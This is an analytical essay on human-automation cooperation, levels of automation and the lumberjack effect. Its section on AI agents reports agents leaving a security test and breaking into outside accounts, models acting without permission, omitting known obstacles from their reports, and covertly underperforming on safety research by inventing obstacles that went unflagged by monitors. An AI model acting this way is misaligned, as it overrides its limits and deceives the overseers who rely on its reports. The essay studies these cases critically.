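In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute. According to EE World, Kaber's opening paper discussed several conceptual criticisms of levels of automation, including that they do not show who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels for the time being, and Endsley also saw a use for them.

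Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed Kaber's willingness to bring teamwork and trust into the models. But they pointed to Price's 1985 complaint that methods for allocating functions presupposed large amounts of data on human performance, adjusted to the conditions of each new design.

Interdependence analysis has the same problem. Someone has to rate how reliably a robot will judge loose ground, and if the robot doesn't exist yet, the rating is a guess. IHMC's experience with the hose also weakens the complaint about building and trying. The table showed that the robot could not check its grip, but the team learned how much this mattered by watching the recorded movements fail. The method can show what kind of trouble to expect, but not how often it will occur. Johnson and colleagues accept part of this, since they tell designers to re-examine the whole system after each change and call the choice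 of mechanisms more an art than a science.

Levels of automation are also useful in large systems. Two capacities with four options each gave 16 paths, but 20 such capacities would give $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, which is too many to examine. Designers can use levels as a coarse description to narrow the field, as Kaber suggested, but a level doesn't specify what to put on the operator's screen. An interdependence analysis is worth the effort for the few functions where a failure would be serious.

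Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that more intelligent systems need more skill at collaborating, which suggests that the analysis will still be needed as machines become more capable. This is plausible where people remain involved, because a more capable robot may make plans that the operator has to understand, unlike one that moves only when steered. It is less plausible for a task that a machine can complete without anyone's help. The letter *The Case for Teamwork* (2019) welcomed the article but objected that the letter's signatories and many others had been making the case for three decades, with theories, computational models and experiments.

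### Agreement and disagreement with Hoc

Hoc and the coactive designers both expect the person and the machine to adjust to each other, and neither requires a common goal. Klein and colleagues mention motorway drivers who share little beyond a wish to avoid accidents, much like the merging drivers who meet Hoc's definition of cooperation. Hoc's common frame of reference is also close to the idea of common ground.

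If a robot and its operator can both place footsteps, Hoc would see possible interference, since they may choose different steps and one must then give way. Johnson and colleagues would see a second way to get the job done. A designer needs both views, because an analysis table can show that two parties can both do a task without settling who decides when they disagree.

A compact also requires agreement, which Hoc's definition does not. A lane-keeping system that eases off when the driver steers is managing interference, as Hoc's definition requires, but it is doubtful that the system has agreed to anything.

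Coactive design gives designers more specific guidance on shared understanding. Johnson (2016), in *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, argues that the relationships between the parties determine what they need to share. For example, an operator who corrects a robot's footsteps needs to know how far its ankles can bend, but can ignore the state of its fingers until it has to pick something up.

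Hoc differs most sharply from Johnson and colleagues on whether a machine can have a role. Hoc would not give a machine one, because a role carries responsibility. Johnson and colleagues design for roles that either a person or a machine can fill, and they want robots to be teammates.

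## Whether machines should be tools or partners

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that computers are not teammates, collaborators or co-active partners, and named Johnson and his colleagues as holding the opposite view. He wanted machines to do a great deal while people stayed in control. He thought Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels had led designers to believe they could not have both.

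### Automation and control on separate axes

Shneiderman had printed a single line from human control to computer automation in a textbook of his own. He replaced it with a chart that has automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical. Four of his examples fill its corners:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano | Digital camera |
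| Low human control | Mousetrap | Airbag |

An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide to inflate it. A pianist plays partly for the pleasure of getting better, and automating the playing would take away that pleasure. A phone camera sets the aperture, focuses and corrects for shaking hands, but the user previews the picture and chooses when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person's face on the screen to refocus.

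The same kind of product can be designed with any combination of high or low automation and high or low human control. Shneiderman's example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated device could use body sensors to choose doses, though these can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A device with more human control could let the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. In the design Shneiderman preferred, the patient squeezes the trigger, software works out a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of the devices.

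He did not want to maximize either automation or human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation, because its designers left an automatic system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so airliners block reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

The chart works well for whole products, but for a single decision, more automation often still means less control. If the user and the camera select different focus points, only one choice can be used. The camera combines high control with high automation mostly because the two apply to different functions, which the profiles of Parasuraman and colleagues can also show. Even the original scale gives the person the final say through level 5. Shneiderman also had no measure of control and called for research to develop one. Still,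 the chart prompts designers to consider what the person can change as well as what the machine does.

### Responsibility and the case for tools

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, before the chart was made, with Licklider on the side of partners and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to extend human intellect, on the side of tools. This division is too sharp, since Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results. In 1997 Shneiderman publicly debated the question with Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on information about their users' interests.

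Shneiderman's main argument is that people who depend on automation are responsible for the outcome, and the machine is not. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that they must therefore be able to anticipate what the machine will do. He recommended interfaces that show people the objects they are working with and let them act on those objects directly, such as by dragging a file to the bin. A machine that starts things on its own is harder to anticipate, so the person should keep the initiative.

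The last step of this argument is weak. A colleague who always announces a plan before acting is easy to anticipate, while a trading program that does exactly what its owner instructed may still cause an unexpected crash. The responsible person needs warning and a way to intervene, and keeping the initiative is one way to get them.

Shneiderman also argued that designers who imagine a teammate may copy people instead of using what computers do well, such as processing data from many sensors. Users may expect more of a "teammate" than it can deliver. Help can also take away tasks people would rather do themselves. He contrasted a robot that clears an older person's table with a small dishwasher built in beside the table, which lets that person put the plates away. He preferred to call future machines "supertools" and "active appliances".

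Some people who work with language models share the worry about responsibility. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers were uneasy about models that contributed to decisions. One user-experience researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They were less uneasy about brainstorming with models, where the output was provisional and the final judgment clearly remained with a person. These are reports of how people felt, so they can't show whether the word "teammate" leads anyone to avoid responsibility.

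### The case for teaming

Researchers who see machines as partners call their subject human-autonomy teaming, or human-AI teaming. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe a shift to this subject from the study of human-automation interaction. They looked to human teams for factors that might matter when a machine joins, and considered social factors central.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report written mainly with military operations in mind, contains the fullest reply to Shneiderman. Its committee accepted that his arguments had merit and that the AI of the time fell well short of a good teammate, but wanted to keep the idea of a team as a standard for designers to work towards.

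The committee based its argument on interdependence. Members of a team adjust to one another and take over when a teammate is busy, which lets the team adapt when conditions change. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them can do this. The committee also expected more capable machines to need more coordination, as Johnson and Vera had argued.

The committee also thought that a teammate did not have to be human. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and dogs and drones joined the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Nobody expects a dog to search as a person would, or puts it in charge. In the committee's view, teammates need not be equal in ability, authority or responsibility, and who controls whom is a separate question. It advised against giving AI human-like features because they could mislead people.

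Later work suggests that "team" is a loose category. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, who talks to whom and how long the team lasts, and found five main types. In one paper in the field, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building, while in another, two people and an AI photographed targets from an aircraft. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one type to another, and note that the usual definitions do not help a researcher tell a teammate from a tool.

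Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) report in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* that a person gave orders to an AI assistant in nearly half of these "teaming" studies. Shneiderman could call most of those assistants tools. Good results from such studies are therefore weak evidence for partnership unless the machine did something a tool would not.

### Fact or design choice

Shneiderman and the committee agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Both want people in charge and hold them responsible for what happens. When the committee says that an AI system can take on roles and responsibilities, it seems to mean assigned work, as when one member of a crew is responsible for navigation. Hoc denied roles to machines, but he meant answering for the result, which the committee also leaves to people.

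Other writers make partnership depend on what the machine is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* quotes critics who think collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. On that view, an AI system could pass every test of teamwork and still not be a partner, and a search dog could not be one either.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) treats partnership almost entirely as an attitude people choose. It proposes that military personnel act as handlers of AI systems, much like people who work with animals. Handlers would regard the system as a teammate, whether or not it is an agent, while staying in charge and bearing the responsibility. This attitude might encourage them to look after the system and learn its faults, but it might also lead them to trust it too much. It does not by itself make the machine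 more cooperative.

Whether machines should be tools or partners is partly a question of fact and partly a choice. A machine's ability to adjust to the people around it is a fact about its behaviour, and it can change with the next model. Employers, courts and designers decide who may approve or stop an action and who is responsible for it, and they cannot settle this by testing the machine. For example, a hospital could keep every decision with its doctors even if its software cooperated perfectly.

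In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) propose recording who does each activity in a research project separately from who has authority over each consequential step, such as approving, redirecting or stopping it. An AI critic may find a flaw in an experiment without having authority to halt it. The person with that authority needs to be able to inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually refuse. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person is in the double bind that Woods described.

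The facts limit the sensible choices. For example, it would be reckless to let a machine act alone if it hides problems from the people responsible for its work.

### AI agents and Hoc's first condition

An AI agent, as the term was commonly used in 2025 and 2026, is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents easily meet Hoc's first condition, that the parties' goals can interfere, at least if a thermostat also counts as having a goal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recalls how OpenAI's agents, while trying to complete their assignment, got out of a cybersecurity test, broke into outside accounts and gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

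Competitors meet this condition as well. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) applies a definition very close to Hoc's to AI agents. Cooperating parties act to reduce interference, while competing parties exploit it for their own success. An agent can cooperate with a senior engineer while competing with the junior programmers who would otherwise have done the work, so whether it is a partner depends on whose partner is meant.

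### Managing the interference

To meet Hoc's second condition, an agent must at least be able to infer what people intend, ask before it acts, keep to a shared plan and report conflicts.

Most experiments are poor guides to these abilities. Qadri and colleagues point out that such experiments typically put strangers together for a short task with a chatbot, a video game character or a person pretending to be an AI. They studied an agent in real teams at a large technology company. Over five months, more than 20 teams used it in their group chats, documents and bug trackers, and it sent over 11,000 responses. The researchers then interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who did not.

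Agents can infer a good deal of what people want, but they miss things that an established colleague would know. An agent called Team Agent could act without a request. It could schedule a meeting when a chat suggested one was needed, or file a bug that people had only discussed. But it struggled with the teams' unwritten customs and disrupted their work. A remark such as "we should talk about this some time" might be a request for a meeting in one team and a polite way to drop the subject in another. The researchers were not evaluating the agent's performance, so they give no error rate to compare with a new human colleague's.

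**Asking before acting.** An agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. Suppose the agent has a probability $p$ of being wrong about what the person wants, a wrong action costs $H$ and a question costs $c$. If the person's answer is always correct, asking is worthwhile when

$$pH>c$$

If answering a question takes someone one minute and undoing an unwanted meeting takes ten, an agent should ask before scheduling the meeting whenever it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the action would delete the team's files, the agent should ask even when it is almost certain it is right.

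According to Digital Trends, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because the model would carry on with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at not giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI tested for this and withheld the model, which suggests that developers can measure whether a model asks permission and may be able to improve this behavior.

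The right threshold also depends on the people involved. Users of Team Agent thought it should earn autonomy gradually instead of having it from the start.

Agents now have some of the means to keep a shared plan. Each team's copy of Team Agent had its own memory of that team, and its designers intended it to point out when new work departed from earlier decisions. But a stored plan becomes a common frame of reference only if the people and the agent understand it in the same way and use it to anticipate each other's actions.

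An older experiment described by the National Academies shows the difference. Two people and a computer program worked as a team to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what information the others would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people then began to behave like the program, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Language models have largely removed the restriction on language, but it is much less clear whether they can anticipate what their teammates need. Of the four abilities, anticipation has the least direct evidence.

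Recent evidence on reporting conflicts is discouraging. GPT-6.1 Astra was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. According to OpenAI's own safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models the company released in November 2026 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

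### Interference that the partner cannot see

OpenAI reported another case of omission that same month. GPT-6 Astra, its main model at the time, did worse work on some AI safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

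The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes an OpenAI test that used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

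Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points when OpenAI also removed attempts in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help, and fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt with even a brief ethical doubt. Doubt therefore seems to be involved, but removing those attempts may also have removed the most sensitive tasks, so the comparison can't prove that doubt caused the gap.

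Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming strategically. Williams thought it more likely that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Some of the tasks involved work a cautious model might avoid, such as training other models to evade monitoring.

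In Hoc's terms, this is a conflict between goals that one party hid from the other. An open refusal would have been more cooperative than the apparent help, because the researchers could have explained the purpose of the work or given it to someone else. A driver can feel a lane-keeping system resist a turn, but the researchers had no such signal and might have concluded that a sound method did not work.

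The finding is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The model was a bad partner, but it was also a tool whose behaviour its users could not predict, and calling it a tool would not have exposed the problem. The detailed logs Shneiderman recommends would have helped only partly, because in most of the sessions that first alerted the staff, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

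### What would settle the factual part

A convincing test would create conflicts on purpose and measure how the agent responds. Researchers could randomly assign real teams to work for several months with either an agent that is free to take the initiative or the same model limited to answering requests. They would then introduce conflicts, such as two instructions that cannot both be carried out or a change of plan that only one team member has heard about.

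For each clash, they would record whether the agent noticed it, whether it spoke up before any harm occurred, and how much of the team's time it used. They would also compare the agent's reports with what it did. Some clashes should come in matched pairs, as in OpenAI's test, to reveal whether the agent cooperates less on work it has doubts about. Giving the same clashes to human colleagues would show what standard is reasonable.

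The trial would have to be large. In everyday use at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of requests for safety and alignment work, which is probably an underestimate of how often it held back. If each request independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one case in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-0.0025)^n$$

With 100 requests this is only about 22%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,200. Even then, someone has to recognise the case when it occurs.

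If the agent that takes the initiative reliably exposed the planted conflicts and saved its team more work than it caused, it would be cooperating in Hoc's sense, at least on that kind of work. If the teams did just as well with the model that only answered requests, Shneiderman's supertool would be the better design for them.

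## Whether more automation makes failures worse

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and several colleagues predict that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works. When it fails, they expect people to do worse than they would have with less automation. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder, and expect it mainly because people will have lost situation awareness.

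*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020; DOA stands for degree of automation) gives the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A highly automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate than a simpler one would as long as it is right, but their performance should suffer more if it makes a mistake.

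Even if this is true, less automation is not always better. Suppose the automation fails in a share $f$ of cases, saves an amount $g$ in every other case and adds a loss $l$ when it fails. More automation is then worthwhile if

$$(1-f)\,g > f\,l$$

If more automation saves 30 seconds in a normal case and adds 20 minutes to a failure, it is worthwhile unless failures occur in more than about one in 41 cases. If a failure could kill someone, the loss from a failure, $l$, is so large that even very rare failures matter.

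### Thirty people and a control task

Endsley and Kaber ran an early test of different degrees of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at several of the ten levels in the researchers' taxonomy. The automation failed several times, and the participants had to recover.

Automation helped people most when it carried out the actions, but only while it worked properly. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This fits the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

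Other results fit this pattern less well. When the computer selected the option, people reported a lower workload and had better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone, perhaps because comparing two sets of options takes time. So the effect depended on which function the computer took over, and did not simply grow with the amount of automation.

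### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They first ranked the conditions within each experiment. Working by hand ranked 0, and the rank rose with higher levels and later stages of automation. This was possible because no experiment compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one. Those two conditions would have had no clear order.

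They then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Finally, they calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau. If $C$ pairs of conditions are in the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ pairs are tied in only one ranking or only the other, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

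Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with either of the other two, with no significant difference between those two. Two of the three pairs have the same order by automation and by performance, and the third is tied on performance, so $\tau = 2/\sqrt{2\times3}\approx0.82$. A value of 1 means the order is perfectly consistent, and −1 means it is perfectly reversed.

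| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with automation | Fell | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, but only the improvement in routine performance was strong. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. On these tests, the results for failure and awareness were significant, and the result for workload was just short of significance. On the more usual two-tailed tests, only the result for routine performance would have been significant.

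Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a value of 1 or −1, whether people recovered one second or one minute later. The researchers chose ranks because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes.

Ranking levels of automation in a single order can also hide which function matters. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the tau between level of automation and performance after a failure was only 0.025, as if automation had made no difference. The ranking hid their finding that people recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

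### Where the harm begins

Onnasch and her co-authors thought the most promising explanation was a boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, much stronger than in the whole set.

The researchers explained the boundary by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A controller who works out a turn has to think about where the aircraft are and can use that knowledge if the software stops, while one who only accepts the software's turns may know much less. The researchers concluded that no medium degree of automation gives the benefits without drawbacks. They wanted people to keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery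 matters.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a failure, and Manzey and Onnasch helped run both. The boundary is a good hypothesis, but two experiments by one group are too few to establish it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on weapon release, gives some indirect support. In one condition, the computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and they tracked more accurately with either form of automation than by hand. However, the experiment compared how people monitor and does not show how they would have coped with a failure.

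### Nuclear operators in a simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results of the 18 experiments applied to complex work, because most of the participants were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their own experiment in full. Eight licensed crews worked in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant, using software that guided them through operating procedures. Each crew worked by hand and at three degrees of automation.

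The crews began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 valves over about half an hour. One valve failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the software could not continue. The crews were supposed to close another valve to block the leak. Later a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, and then an automatic shutdown of the reactor, brought the same fault back.

More automation did not slow the crews' responses, worsen their performance or lower their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores.

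*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes this experiment and three others from nuclear simulators. In one from 2002, on a French simulator, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but automation did not affect their workload, their awareness or how they handled failures. Most of the participants were engineers, though, and they worked alone and did not have to use the software.

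In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The experimenters searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what the process was doing and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drops in performance had not occurred.

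The slides also include a result that favours the lumberjack effect. At higher degrees of automation, operators in the eight-crew experiment reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and thought they cooperated less well with the software.

### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research with experts in realistic settings, but raised five objections to the experiment:

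1. The valve failed, and the software that helped the operators did not.
2. The measure of situation awareness was unsuitable.
3. Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to what the operators reported.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
5. Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off.

The objection about awareness is strong. After each scenario, operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the experimenters compared the ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the fault kept coming back, so operators were not recalling an isolated event. That makes the ratings more meaningful, but they still do not show whether operators knew the state of the plant at the time.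 The rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

The sample of eight crews is also a problem. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%, so a large effect is unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter in a power station.

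The operators' reports are harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain them. The operators' workload ratings did not rise, which is evidence against the possibility that they found the work harder and made up for it with extra effort. The reports are a reason to look for a problem that the performance measures missed, but they do not show that there was one.

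The lack of a measure of routine performance matters less, because researchers can still test whether people handle failures worse with more automation. A full test of the trade-off, however, requires measuring both routine performance and how people handle failures.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and continued to warn designers that the lumberjack effect lacked support in complex work. Endsley later joined the critics and accepted most of the objections, but not the one about the valve, because she thought many real automation failures were of this kind.

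### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement about the valve is the most important one, because it determines what the lumberjack effect predicts. If a pump breaks while the software is working properly, more capable software may help people find the fault. But if the software gives bad advice, people have to notice that it is wrong, and those who have relied on it most may be least able to do so. Wickens and colleagues meant their prediction to apply to software failures.

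The stuck valve falls between these cases. The software stopped and left the crew to deal with the problem, though it was not at fault. The crew had a clear sign that something was wrong, which they would not have had if the software had carried on and reported every valve closed. The experiment is good evidence about automation that stops, but provides little evidence about automation that misleads.

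Skraaning and Jamieson took up the question of definition in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers defined failure too narrowly or too broadly, and proposed three main categories:

- In an elementary failure, a function breaks down by itself, for example because it loses power or contains a programming error.
- In a systemic failure, the automation may work as its designers intended, but bad information or an unforeseen situation leads it astray. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, false sensor data set off an automated function.
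- In a breakdown of interaction, people cannot tell what the automation is doing, for example because it has entered a hidden mode.

Experiments have concentrated on a few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from driving research into the categories and found that only two studies had used systemic failures. None of the 15 commentaries on the article defended the usual choice of failures as realistic.

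The commentaries disagreed about what to do instead. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed out that the idea of an automation failure becomes less useful as people define the system more broadly. If the system includes training, management and maintenance, almost any accident could count as an automation failure. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on skills, rules and knowledge, a standard way of describing how people control their actions.

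*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the crew can see. Automation can perform as designed and still contribute to an accident if the interface does not show the pilots what the automation is doing. This emphasis on the interface is the most useful suggestion for testing the lumberjack effect. A pilot whose aircraft is losing speed does not know at first whether the cause is a broken sensor or a programming error. The pilot's chances depend more on whether there is a warning, how much time is left and what the instruments show than on the cause.

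Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the three categories of failure. Until someone does, experimenters would do better to vary a failure's visible features than to debate its category.

### Trains

Rail signalling offers a test with real equipment and experts. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a training simulator that worked like their own workstation, in three ways:

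- by hand, setting a route for every train
- with automatic routes, which sent each train along a fixed path unless the signaller cancelled it
- with Automatic Route Setting, which used the timetable to set routes and resolve conflicts between trains

Halfway through each 30-minute session, the experimenters announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signallers had to send trains around it. The signallers could not rely on the automatic system to make the right decisions in such a disruption.

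| | By hand | Automatic routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance score for the session | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply with the highest degree of automation, as one would expect when people suddenly have to get involved, but it was still lower than when signallers worked by hand on a normal day. Performance was also best with the most automation, although the difference between the two automated methods was not significant.

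With Automatic Route Setting, the signallers spent about six minutes of each 15-minute period sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked by hand. Such relaxed watching could make an unexpected error harder to notice, but the experiment could not test this because the experimenters announced the disruption. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and the simulator gave one performance score for the whole session, so a gain before the closure could hide a loss after it.

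The results support the prediction that automation helps in routine work. They also show that experts can handle a disruption in highly automated work if someone tells them about the disruption and they have time to act.

Both sides can cite some of the evidence from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with software that detected conflicts between aircraft. According to Balfe and colleagues, the experiment showed that the software improved performance when it identified every conflict correctly. In a table based on the 2014 meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment as showing no effect on any measure. Controllers did somewhat better by hand than with unreliable software, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.14$). Endsley counts this as a trend in favour of the lumberjack effect, but the ranking method would treat it as a tie.

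Research on nuclear procedures is divided as well. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for emergencies and found that a high level of automation improved performance and lowered mental workload, but reduced situation awareness. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern for normal operation, but Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite for situation awareness.

### Cars

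Far more people now supervise automation on the road than in power stations. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

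Research on partially automated cars found no significant difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it, although automation is usually expected to lower workload. Supervising may take as much effort as driving, or the measures may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Drivers of partially automated cars were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone.

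Automation could plausibly make failures worse if drivers look away, since a driver who is reading a message will be slower to see that the car has missed a lane marking. Drivers may also look away more as they gain experience with the system. In one study, Naujoks and colleagues found no overall difference in how much drivers did other things, but drivers who already knew the system did more of them when it was on.

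Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis left out studies that looked only at taking over control, so it does not show how well drivers respond when the automation fails. The simulator experiment by Flemisch's group provides more direct evidence. When the steering automation failed, only the drivers who shared control stayed on the road. The lumberjack effect is easiest to see when automation fails suddenly and leaves almost no time to react.

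Endsley classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, collected by Valerie Gawron, and judged that 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that these problems occur among trained professionals. It can't show that more automation makes them more common, because the list leaves out accidents with little automation and all the flights on which pilots recovered.

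### AI systems

AI that recommends a diagnosis or a decision is past the boundary that Onnasch and her co-authors proposed. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that such systems often automate a person's reasoning when their designers meant only to support it. The person may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. The paper argues that this is likely, but does not test what people do when the AI is wrong.

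AI also tends to fail in the way that should be hardest on the people who rely on it. When a language model makes a mistake, it usually gives a wrong answer that reads as well as a right one, and it seldom stops with an alarm. The nuclear crews had an easier problem because their software stopped.

In the Polish study, endoscopists working without AI found adenomas less often after their centres had introduced it. This comes close to measuring performance after automation is withdrawn, but the study compared having AI with not having it. To test the lumberjack effect, researchers would need to compare software that only marks a suspicious area with software that also recommends what to do about it.

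### An experiment that both sides could accept

There is good evidence, from laboratories and some realistic work, that more automation improves routine performance. Its effect on workload varies with the kind of work. The claim that more automation makes failures worse is plausible when the machine misleads people or leaves them very little time to respond, but little evidence supports it as a general law, particularly for professionals who can see that something has gone wrong. Designers should treat it as a risk to test for.

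A convincing experiment would need professionals doing realistic work, as Jamieson and Skraaning want, and a failure of the automation itself, as Wickens and colleagues want. Air traffic controllers would be suitable because researchers can test them one at a time, whereas each crew in a nuclear simulator takes several operators. The controllers would use one of three versions of the same software for resolving conflicts:

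- a version that shows the predicted conflict
- a version that also recommends a turn
- a version that sends the turn to the aircraft unless the controller objects within 20 seconds

Researchers would assign the versions at random and have each controller work several simulated shifts, so that they could measure routine performance and the controllers could get used to the software. During the shifts, the researchers would measure awareness of the current traffic by asking short questions, such as which of two aircraft is higher.

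Near the end, each controller would face only one failure, because real failures are rare and people usually detect later ones better than the first. For half of the controllers, the software would stop and sound an alarm. For the others, it would keep working with a false altitude for one aircraft, which a careful controller could discover from the pilot's radio reports. The researchers would record whether the controller noticed the problem, how long that took and how close the aircraft came to each other.

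The experiment would need about 192 controllers, so several countries would probably have to take part. If 90% of controllers catch the false altitude with one version and 60% with another, researchers need about 32 controllers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing three versions with two kinds of failure requires six groups.

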